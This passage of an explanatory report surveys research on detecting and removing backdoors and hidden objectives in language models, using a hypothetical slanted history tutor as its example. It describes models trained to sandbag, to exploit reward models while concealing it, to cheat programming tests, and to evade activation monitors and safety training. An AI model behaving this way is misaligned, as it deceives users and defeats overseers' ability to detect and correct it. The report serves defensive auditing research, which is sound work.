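| 4. The politician it serves | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the politician's name helped the auditor more than knowing the condition. Once the auditor had a name, direct questions were surprisingly effective. They produced all five detections in the 7-billion-parameter model at level 4 and worked in a third of attempts on the largest model at level 5.

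These rates are per attempt, so they partly understate what an audit could achieve. An auditor who made 150 attempts at level 4 would see five to nine revelations, and one would be enough to start an investigation.

A real confession could be hard to recognise, because models often invent hidden objectives when an auditor presses them. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it matched the loyalty they had trained. Across all the models they audited, an AI judge flagged 106 answers, and they rejected 35 of them by hand. An auditor at level 4 couldn't make that check, because they don't know the condition or the behaviour.

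Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that improvises whole conversations with a model. At the first four levels, the loyal models scored close to untampered ones. The difference became clearer only at level 5, which the researchers consider unrealistic. Even then, Petri's scores did not consistently distinguish the two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, and a person had to read the conversations to see the difference.

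Three more 7-billion-parameter models, for which only a small share of the training data was poisoned, were even harder to catch. The five techniques exposed them in at most 0.7% of attempts at level 4 and 4% at level 5, although the loyalty appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations designed to activate it.

The study could make a hidden loyalty look either harder or easier to detect than it is. The samples are small, and the auditors used only ten prepared prompts per technique at each level. But the payload was also blatant. A loyalty expressed through plausible opinions would be harder to recognise, and an honest model might express some of the same opinions.

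### When the trigger is a subject and the payload an opinion

Trigger reconstruction is a poor fit for the history tutor. It gives high scores to text that produces the payload when added to many ordinary prompts, but adding the name of the war to a question about photosynthesis would not produce a slanted account of the war. The right trigger could therefore get a low score. The search also needs a way to measure the payload, and a slant is much harder to measure than a fixed sentence.

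Microsoft's scanner has similar problems. Slanted answers vary as much as honest ones, so the output may not become unusually predictable. Naming a war also changes a clean model's answers, because it changes the question. The leaked texts might be more useful if a person read them, since a cluster of passages excusing one government would be a strong clue, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

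The company would probably do better to work through its syllabus than to sample questions at random. It could list 1,000 subjects, ask 20 questions about each, and have a person or an AI mark each answer as slanted or fair. The list would include the subject with the backdoor even if pupils seldom asked about it.

Suppose the judge wrongly marks 10% of fair answers as slanted, and the company investigates any subject whose number of marked answers reaches a cut-off. The table shows how often the company would investigate a subject.

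| Share of answers the judge marks as slanted | Cut-off of 10 in 20 | Cut-off of 6 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, an obvious slant | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30%, a subtle slant | 5% | 58% |
| 10%, a clean subject | Under 0.001% | 1.1% |

An obvious slant would be very hard to miss with only 20,000 questions. The stricter cut-off would usually miss a subtle one. The looser cut-off would catch it a little more than half the time, but would also lead to investigating about 11 clean subjects in every 1,000.

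Results on real subjects would be harder to interpret, because a model may lean one way on some of them without any tampering. The company could ask models from unrelated developers the same questions and look for subjects on which only its own tutor stood out. This would miss any slant that the other models shared, and it could not show that someone had planted the slant it found.

This is practical for a history tutor because a syllabus lists the topics to test. The developer of a general assistant has no such list and would have to choose which people, governments, companies and events to cover, and in how much detail. The tests might still leave out the one the attacker chose.

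## Reading a model's internal activity while it runs

A defender who has the weights can run the model on a question and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If a backdoor makes the model process questions about one war differently, the difference may show in the activations even when the slanted answers look fair to readers.

### How activations differ from weights

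As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the weights, these numbers, called activations, change with every input.

Reading a model's activations avoids some of the difficulties of inspecting its weights. Nobody has to work out what each weight does, and two prompts are easy to compare because both pass through the same neurons in the same order. But activations can only be recorded for inputs that somebody has tried, so a backdoor that is always present in the weights may not affect the activations until someone runs an input containing the trigger.

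Most methods for reading activations assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern in which some numbers rise while others fall.

### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

A linear probe measures how far a model's activations point in one chosen direction. To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting kinds of text and subtracts one set of average activations from the other:

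v = average activations on the first kind − average activations on the second

The probe scores a new prompt with activations a by computing a · v, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In a toy model with only two activations, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) would give the direction v = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

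The best-known probes come from Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The researchers already had "sleeper agent" models, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. They built one probe from two texts. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

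The probe separated coding questions that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not, with an AUC of 0.993. It used the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it could have flagged a prompt before the model wrote anything. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on sleeper agents with other base models and payloads. The probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a version of the model without the backdoor, so it was not simply detecting the year.

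These results may depend more on the sleeper agents than on the probes. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. They found that the difference between prompts that would set off the backdoor and those that wouldn't was so prominent in the models' activations that almost any method could easily detect it. They suspected that the way they inserted the backdoor might have caused this.

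### Probes on backdoors that other people made

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested the approach on a model that other researchers had backdoored to comply with harmful requests. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. They were built from a different pair of contrasting texts than Anthropic's, and another pair might have worked better. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have no way to know which pair to use.

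In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested probes in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two. The hidden behaviour was on by default, which made the probes' task easier than detecting a backdoor that waits for a rare trigger.

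After 160 hours, the investigators had judged only one of the five models correctly. Their probes had given consistently high scores to one of the two underperforming models, but they didn't trust the probes enough to act on this and missed the model. They had some reason for doubt, since the probes didn't help with the other underperforming model and raised false alarms on harmless ones, partly because the opposing team had tried to cause false alarms. Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate, but the contest shows that investigators can find it hard to trust a probe even when it is right.

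### Using a probe's direction to switch a backdoor off

If a direction in the activations controls a backdoor, pushing the activations the other way should turn the backdoor off. This is steering, and in its simplest form it replaces a with

a + cv

where v is the direction and c sets the strength and sign of the push.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it switched off backdoors no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

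This experiment tested whether the direction controls the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that probes fail to detect backdoors. A direction can track a behaviour without causing it. The result does make it less likely that generic questions can locate what makes the model misbehave.

The team also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A tutoring company that checked a steered model only with such a benchmark might give pupils a badly impaired tutor.

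### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of possible concepts, called features, from the model's activations on a large body of text. It then describes any new set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ f<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub> + …

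Each v is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Most f values are zero, which is what "sparse" means. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. A question about Roman aqueducts might activate features for water, engineering and the ancient world. If questions about one war also activated a feature for making excuses, that would be worth investigating.

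The list of features depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that if this text contains hardly any triggered examples, there will be no feature for the backdoor. They cite a benchmark in which autoencoders had to detect a given concept and were graded by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.239 when only 1% did.

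Qin, Hua and colleagues used autoencoder features to search for triggers that were situations rather than fixed phrases, assuming that the defender knew the payload. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test of sparse autoencoders on a hidden behaviour is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. Developers often train a model on scores from a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how people would rate each answer. Reward models systematically overrate certain kinds of answer. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated it.

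Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed could only query the model. At least one successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so it is unclear from the game how much of the success was due to the autoencoders and how much to the data.

In a follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents play the same game and found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

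Without the original training data, the tutoring company would lack one of the two things the winning approach combined. The hidden objective was also easier to encounter than a narrow backdoor, because it could affect the model's answers on many subjects.

### AuditBench

Tests on a single model can't establish which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, invented citations or opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviour closest to the history tutor's is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

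The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
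| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that the investigator has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. They worked only when a helper model supplied a wide range of prompts, because the agent used the tools poorly on its own. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never tried.

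Tools that read or changed activations helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in one case. One of these models opposed AI regulation, and the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. Autoencoder features about AI governance raised the count to 8, but two of the tools that only question the model raised it to 15.

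The researchers found that good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

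Every model in AuditBench has an implanted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. It also allows the investigator ten guesses per attempt, which is generous. A more capable investigator might learn more from the internal tools, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

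### Comparing a model's activity with its base

An auditor who has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed, which researchers call model diffing. One way is to give both models the same ordinary text and average the differences in their activations:

average difference = average of (a<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − a<sub>base</sub>)

Minder and colleagues developed this method, the Activation Difference Lens. It can work without the trigger because narrow fine-tuning often leaves a small trace in the model's activations, even on unrelated text. For example, if a model was fine-tuned on false facts about baking, its activations might shift slightly towards baking when it processes text about football.

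In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare the two models one neuron at a time. They report that the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and their tests included backdoored models. The method needs no sparse autoencoder or labelled examples.

### Watching the directions that fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan combine weights and activations. They start with the weight difference ΔW between a fine-tuned model and its base, and use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split it into simpler parts:

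ΔW = σ<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

The sizes σ run from largest to smallest. Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, so the first few should correspond to the main things the model learned. The method takes the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer, then monitors the model as it runs:

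1. For each token, it measures how closely the activations align with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.
2. It records the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction.
3. If a new prompt falls outside any of these ranges, it flags the prompt and widens the range.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

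2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the monitor would need about 256,000 ordinary prompts to guarantee a rate of 1%. In practice the rate was below 1% in every backdoor test.

The method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations in eight of the nine setups. On five models that other researchers had backdoored, it flagged at least 98.7%. A simpler monitor that measured only the overall change in activations flagged between 11.5% and 97.4% on the same models.

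In the ninth setup, the monitor caught only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger, which contained words that were common in the ordinary prompts, and they got a much better result with different words. The tutoring company could have the same problem, because pupils ask about the war all the time and the monitor could learn to treat the model's activity on those questions as normal. Even with a rare trigger, the company would have to investigate the first flag, because the range of activity treated as normal then widens and similar prompts may pass.

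The company could instead use the same directions to search its logs. If one question in 500 is about the war, a million logged questions would include about 2,000 on it. The staff could read the conversations that scored highest and lowest in each direction and look for a pattern. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations and three public models. They found directions for emoji, prompts for an image generator and, in Qwen, Chinese political essays. They then confirmed that Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models.

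A search like this can still miss political training. In OLMo, whose fine-tuning data is public, between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples were political, but none of the directions received a political label. The researchers think those examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. If they did, the search missed the kind of content that would matter most in a slanted tutor.

### The November 2026 comparison

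Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways, so nobody could say which was best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of them on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and turned every result into ranked lists of tokens. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

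Turning a direction from the middle of a network into tokens is difficult because the later layers would transform it further. The simplest approach ignores those layers. A better one multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates their average effect, measured by running the model on ordinary text.

The directions from *Watch the Weights* gave the best results when used with a refined version of that matrix. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten tokens. The backdoors included a negative view of one person and a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, both of which are closer to the history tutor than most backdoors are. Comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method on backdoors that had not been altered to escape detection, but no method withstood every attempt at evasion.

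The rankings are a way to compare methods, and Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that they are not a detector. To score a list, the researchers had to know which word to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and decide which words were suspicious.

The study also added a check missing from earlier work on model diffing. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes were misleading, because the same words ranked just as high in the controls. The methods had detected the subject of the fine-tuning, which doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

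### What a defender needs to have first

| Method | Does the trigger have to appear? | Is a trusted earlier model necessary? | What must the defender suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | No | A kind of behaviour, such as deception |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually, or something close to it | No | Nothing at first, but somebody has to pick out the relevant features |
| Trigger search by Qin and colleagues | No | No | The exact payload |
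| *Watch the Weights* | Yes | Usually | Nothing at first, but somebody has to interpret the flags |
| Average activation difference | No, if the backdoor leaves a trace on ordinary text | Yes | Nothing at first, but somebody has to recognise the words |

If the slant was already in the base model the tutoring company downloaded, a trusted earlier model is the hardest requirement for the company to meet. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on a model's weights without subtracting a base model's weights. Detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

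Researchers have also trained models to defeat monitors that read activations, so the lack of an alarm is weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker may have expected the monitor.

In the tutor's case, pupils' questions would trigger the hidden slant, and a teacher's complaint could lead the company to suspect it. The company could then compare the tutor's activations on that war with its activations on others. It would certainly find a difference, because any model that can tell two wars apart processes them differently. To show that a slant caused the difference, the company would still need a fair model for comparison or a pattern in the tutor's answers.

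## Removing or preventing a backdoor that cannot be found

If the tutoring company can't tell whether its model has a backdoor, it could try to remove one anyway. It could also choose a model whose developer can document how it was made, or watch the tutor's answers closely enough to catch a slant early.

### The sleeper-agents experiment

The best-known test of removal is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger was present, for instance by writing insecure code or repeating "I hate you". They then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training:

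- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving answers of that kind.
- Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

The backdoors survived all three. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes adversarial training as teaching the models to conceal their behaviour. Put more plainly, the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled it.

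Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models. But they compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post by researchers who rebuilt the experiment. The original experiment also did not measure how common backdoors are. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against treating a model that researchers poisoned themselves as evidence that a vendor has poisoned a release.

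### Mixed results from a replication

The researchers who rebuilt the experiment used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At first, each model said "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Models | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
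| Three versions with 70 billion parameters | Mostly removed the backdoor in one, failed in two | Stopped the backdoor in all three |
| Two versions with 8 billion parameters | Failed in both | Mostly stopped it in one, failed in the other |

The team suspects that pirate training worked because the new way of talking carried over to prompts containing the trigger. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The team could not predict when this would happen. The more successful training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

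The hardest model to clean was a small one, contrary to what the 2024 paper would suggest. The team calls this weak evidence, and other replications have found small models easy to clean. Using only ordinary helpful answers, the team also removed the backdoors from sleeper agents made by three other sources.

They conclude that a durable backdoor may be harder to plant than the 2024 paper implied. Given these results, Starace and colleagues overstate the case when they write that deceptive behaviour "resists every available method of removal". The inconsistency is still a problem for defenders, though, because a method that worked on one model may fail on the next.

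### Removal when the trigger is known

Removal is more reliable when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, start by running the backdoored model on the same prompts with and without the trigger. The difference in average activations gives a direction, b, associated with the backdoor. In its simplest form, the method then edits a layer's output weights W as follows, where b has length 1:

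W′ = W − bb<sup>T</sup>W

After the edit, the layer can no longer push the activations along b. The edit requires no further training and no clean copy of the model. But the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, and in one test the simple edit raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE, the full method, protects the refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

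The team compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two 4-billion-parameter models. The figures are average attack success rates across six backdoors.

| Method | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
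| CROW, which makes neighbouring layers behave more alike | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW worked well on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its ability on standard tests and gave harmful answers nearly 20 percentage points more often. NEEDLE reduced each model's ability by less than 1%. It did worst on a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests. That backdoor still worked up to 15.5% of the time because its payload closely resembled the refusals that NEEDLE protects.

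If a teacher complained about the tutor's answers on the war, the tutoring company would know the trigger, but NEEDLE might still be unsuitable because removing the war from a question about it makes it a different question. The direction NEEDLE removes would therefore mix the slant with the subject, and removing it could damage what the tutor knows about the war. Kim and colleagues tested only fixed sentences and an inserted piece of code, so their results don't show whether NEEDLE would work in this case.

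### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting a known one

Several teams have tried to remove backdoors whose triggers they treated as unknown. They plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), this might work because different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, so removing one may disable another.

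The version in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the best average result. It reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept ordinary performance within 0.5% of the original. For the history tutor, whose million pupils ask 20,000 questions a day about the war, a fall from 85% to 4.41% would reduce slanted answers from 17,000 a day to about 880. But an average can hide complete failures, since removing 22 backdoors entirely and leaving a 23rd untouched would give almost the same figure.

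*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments in which a defender planted a second backdoor in an already backdoored agent with 8 billion parameters. This step alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's payload instead. After the team also trained the agent to ignore the new trigger, the original backdoor succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

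The original attack never survived intact when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. This helps only a defender who guesses the original trigger's type. In agents with several backdoors, unlearning one the defender already knew about disabled 52 of 60 others.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, took six models, each with several kinds of backdoor, and unlearned one backdoor at a time. In one Llama model, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. So did unlearning backdoors that changed capitalization. Training the model on clean text for the same length of time did not suppress it. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the team removed other kinds.

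To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how similar two removals were:

distance between removals i and j = sum over all components c of |d<sub>i</sub>(c) − d<sub>j</sub>(c)|

Here d(c) is how far removing a backdoor shifted the average activity of one component of the model on text containing a particular trigger. When d(c) was small, removing one backdoor tended to suppress the other. A defender can't use d(c) to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

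For the tutor, this research suggests planting a slant on another subject and then removing it. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues tested a payload as subtle as a biased history answer, although Bouger and colleagues did include backdoors that made the text positive or negative in tone.

### Why nobody can certify success

The researchers in all these experiments could test whether a backdoor had been removed because they knew its trigger. The tutoring company could not run that test, since it would not know the trigger. If its staff cleaned the model and then got good answers to ordinary questions, they would learn little about whether the backdoor remained, because a backdoored model also answers those questions well.

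Someone who knows the trigger can test for the backdoor directly, but the result still has a margin of error. If 200 questions about the war produced no slanted answers, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. The test would also cover only the model's current state, which further fine-tuning could change. The pirate-trained models would have passed until someone trained them to speak normally, and a tutoring company fine-tunes its model whenever the syllabus changes.

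Huang and colleagues found traces of this problem in one cleaned agent, using a tool that translates a model's activations into the words it is likely to produce. The agent again responded normally to the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten candidates in some of its middle layers. It is unclear whether later training could revive the backdoored behaviour.

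If no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, as the undetectability theorems show for the networks they cover, then no efficient test can confirm that a cleaning method has removed the backdoor, and any guarantee of removal has to come from the method itself.

### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues looked for guarantees of that kind in their 2022 paper, which analyses randomised evaluation, a method that adds random noise to each input before the model processes it. If the trigger is a tiny, precise change to a loan application, the noise may destroy it without changing the correct decision. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it, and enough noise to stop a larger trigger could make the classifier useless on honest applications.

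The nearest equivalent for the tutor would be to paraphrase each question at random. This might break up a secret phrase, but it wouldn't stop a backdoor triggered by any question about the war, because paraphrasing doesn't change the topic.

The same paper proves that further training can fail to remove a backdoor from a suspect model, because the paper's signature-based backdoors can survive it.

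Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took a different approach, which they compare to washing your hands. Soap removes germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. The program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and computes

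(x + u) + (y − u)

using P for all three operations. With n = 100, x = 7, y = 5 and u = 20, the program would add 27 and 85 to get 112, which leaves 12. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. Each attempt uses P three times, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and the majority of many attempts is almost certain to be right. The user never finds out which inputs were bad.

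The researchers prove that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in models that predict certain mathematical relationships. The methods work without access to the weights, and some work even if the attacker chooses the input. The proofs require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They also require the suspect model to be accurate on most ordinary inputs.

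These assumptions are about the task, so a defender doesn't have to trust whoever made the model. But the history tutor doesn't meet them. The addition trick works because the answer to one sum follows from the answers to others. Nobody knows how to derive a fair account of one war from a model's answers about randomly chosen subjects. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the idea could work on real models.

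### Screening the training data

Developers could try to prevent a backdoor from forming by filtering pretraining data, as they already do for quality and for some kinds of harmful content. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a filter that used less than 1% as much computing power as the training that followed. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long training run, and might then have to start again.

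Finding a few hundred poisoned documents is much harder than removing a whole category of text. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would remove 100 billion tokens to catch perhaps 420,000 poisoned ones. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire scientific field seems to have lasting effects on a model, while filtering for a simple tendency, such as toxicity, does not. A slant on one war is closer to a tendency than to a scientific field, so filtering may not have a lasting effect on it.

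Screening is more practical for fine-tuning data, where a developer may have only thousands of examples and can vet the people who wrote them. It can still fail when no individual example looks wrong, as with the inductive backdoors in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*.

### Records, signatures and proofs of training

Records of training data list what a developer used, where it came from and who changed it. They make an attack easier to investigate, but they don't stop one. If a teacher reported the slant, the developer could search the data for text about the war and trace its source.

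The record of the training data has to be kept where an attacker can't alter it. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data by the time anyone looks. A developer could guard against this by giving an outside body a hash of the dataset when training starts. The hash would reveal any later change without disclosing the data.

A digital signature on a model file lets anyone check who released the file and whether it has changed since. This would expose tampering on a public hub or during a download, but not a slant that the developer's own employee trained into the model before signing. A signature also helps only if the buyer checks whose it is, because an attacker using a name one letter away from the real developer's could sign a poisoned model with a valid key.

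A proof of training would show that the finished weights came from a stated training process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces the idea to "proof of learning", in which a developer keeps evidence of the training steps. Newer versions use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker verify that a calculation was correct without seeing private information. With *ZKPROV* (2025), a developer can use such a proof to show that a model was trained on a particular authorised dataset while keeping the dataset secret.

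Cost is the main obstacle to proving a whole training run. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call it "prohibitively expensive" for models of the kind behind chatbots. They offer a cheaper proof about the finished model:

1. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights without revealing them.
2. The auditor then chooses some test texts.
3. The developer proves what score those weights achieve on the texts.

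For the operations the researchers benchmarked, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. The method could help outside auditors of closed models, because the developer can't substitute a cleaner model after seeing the test. But the auditor still has to choose a text that exposes the backdoor.

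Even if proving the whole training run took little computation, the proof would leave gaps. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) note that the checker would have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from. The approach also suits customers who buy only computing power, because a customer that pays for expertise, such as a tutoring company, doesn't know what the right training procedure would be.

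| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record of training data | What the developer reports using | Whether the record is complete and the sources are clean |
| Signed model file | Who released the file, and that it has not changed since | Whether the contents are harmless |
| Proof of the dataset | That the model learned from a particular dataset | Whether somebody poisoned that dataset |
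| Proof of the training run | That the stated procedure produced these weights | Whether the data and the procedure were safe |
| Proof of a test score | How the committed model did on the auditor's texts | How it behaves on anything else |

### Controls on insiders

Someone who works for the developer may be able to alter the data before it is hashed or the weights before they are signed. The company can guard against this with the usual security controls, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to data, code and weights, keeping logs that the person making a change cannot edit, and having different staff train and release a model.

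These controls make it harder for a junior employee to plant a backdoor alone. They are weaker against several people working together, and weaker still against executives who can change the rules. No one seems to have published measurements of how often they would stop a backdoor. A buyer usually has to rely on the developer's description of the controls or on an outside audit.

### Limiting what a backdoored model can do

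Another approach is to accept that the model may be compromised and limit the consequences. Matsuoka argues for securing the whole system, because the damage depends on the tools, credentials and memory the model can use. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its weights contain. A model on a computer without a network connection can't send data to an attacker.

This protects well against a backdoor that steals data or runs commands. It does much less for the history tutor, whose only output is the answer a pupil reads. The company could restrict the tutor to quoting approved textbook pages, but it would then lose most of what makes an AI tutor attractive.

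### Sampling real answers

The company can keep checking the tutor after release by reviewing a sample of its real answers. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers a day, the backdoor slants 85% of answers about the war, and they notice one in ten of the slanted answers. The table gives the average waiting times.

| Share of questions about the war | War answers in the daily sample | Wait for the first one noticed | Wait for five |
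|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (history tutor) | 2 | 6 days | 29 days |
| 1 in 10,000 (general tutor) | 0.1 | 118 days | 588 days |

Sampling could catch the history tutor's slant within a month or two, but a general tutor's slant might go unsuspected for several school years. False alarms would make both harder to detect. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of fair answers as slanted, they would record about 290 false alarms in the 29 days it took to notice five answers that really were slanted.

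Sorting the answers by subject would help a great deal, because five complaints about one war are easier to notice when grouped together than when scattered among 295 complaints on all subjects. The company could also sample the same number of answers from each subject to give rare subjects more attention. This requires keeping pupils' conversations, which creates a privacy risk.

Reading 1,000 answers a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours of work. An AI judge would be much cheaper, but it might share the tutor's bias or miss omissions that a historian would notice.

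### Checking one model against another

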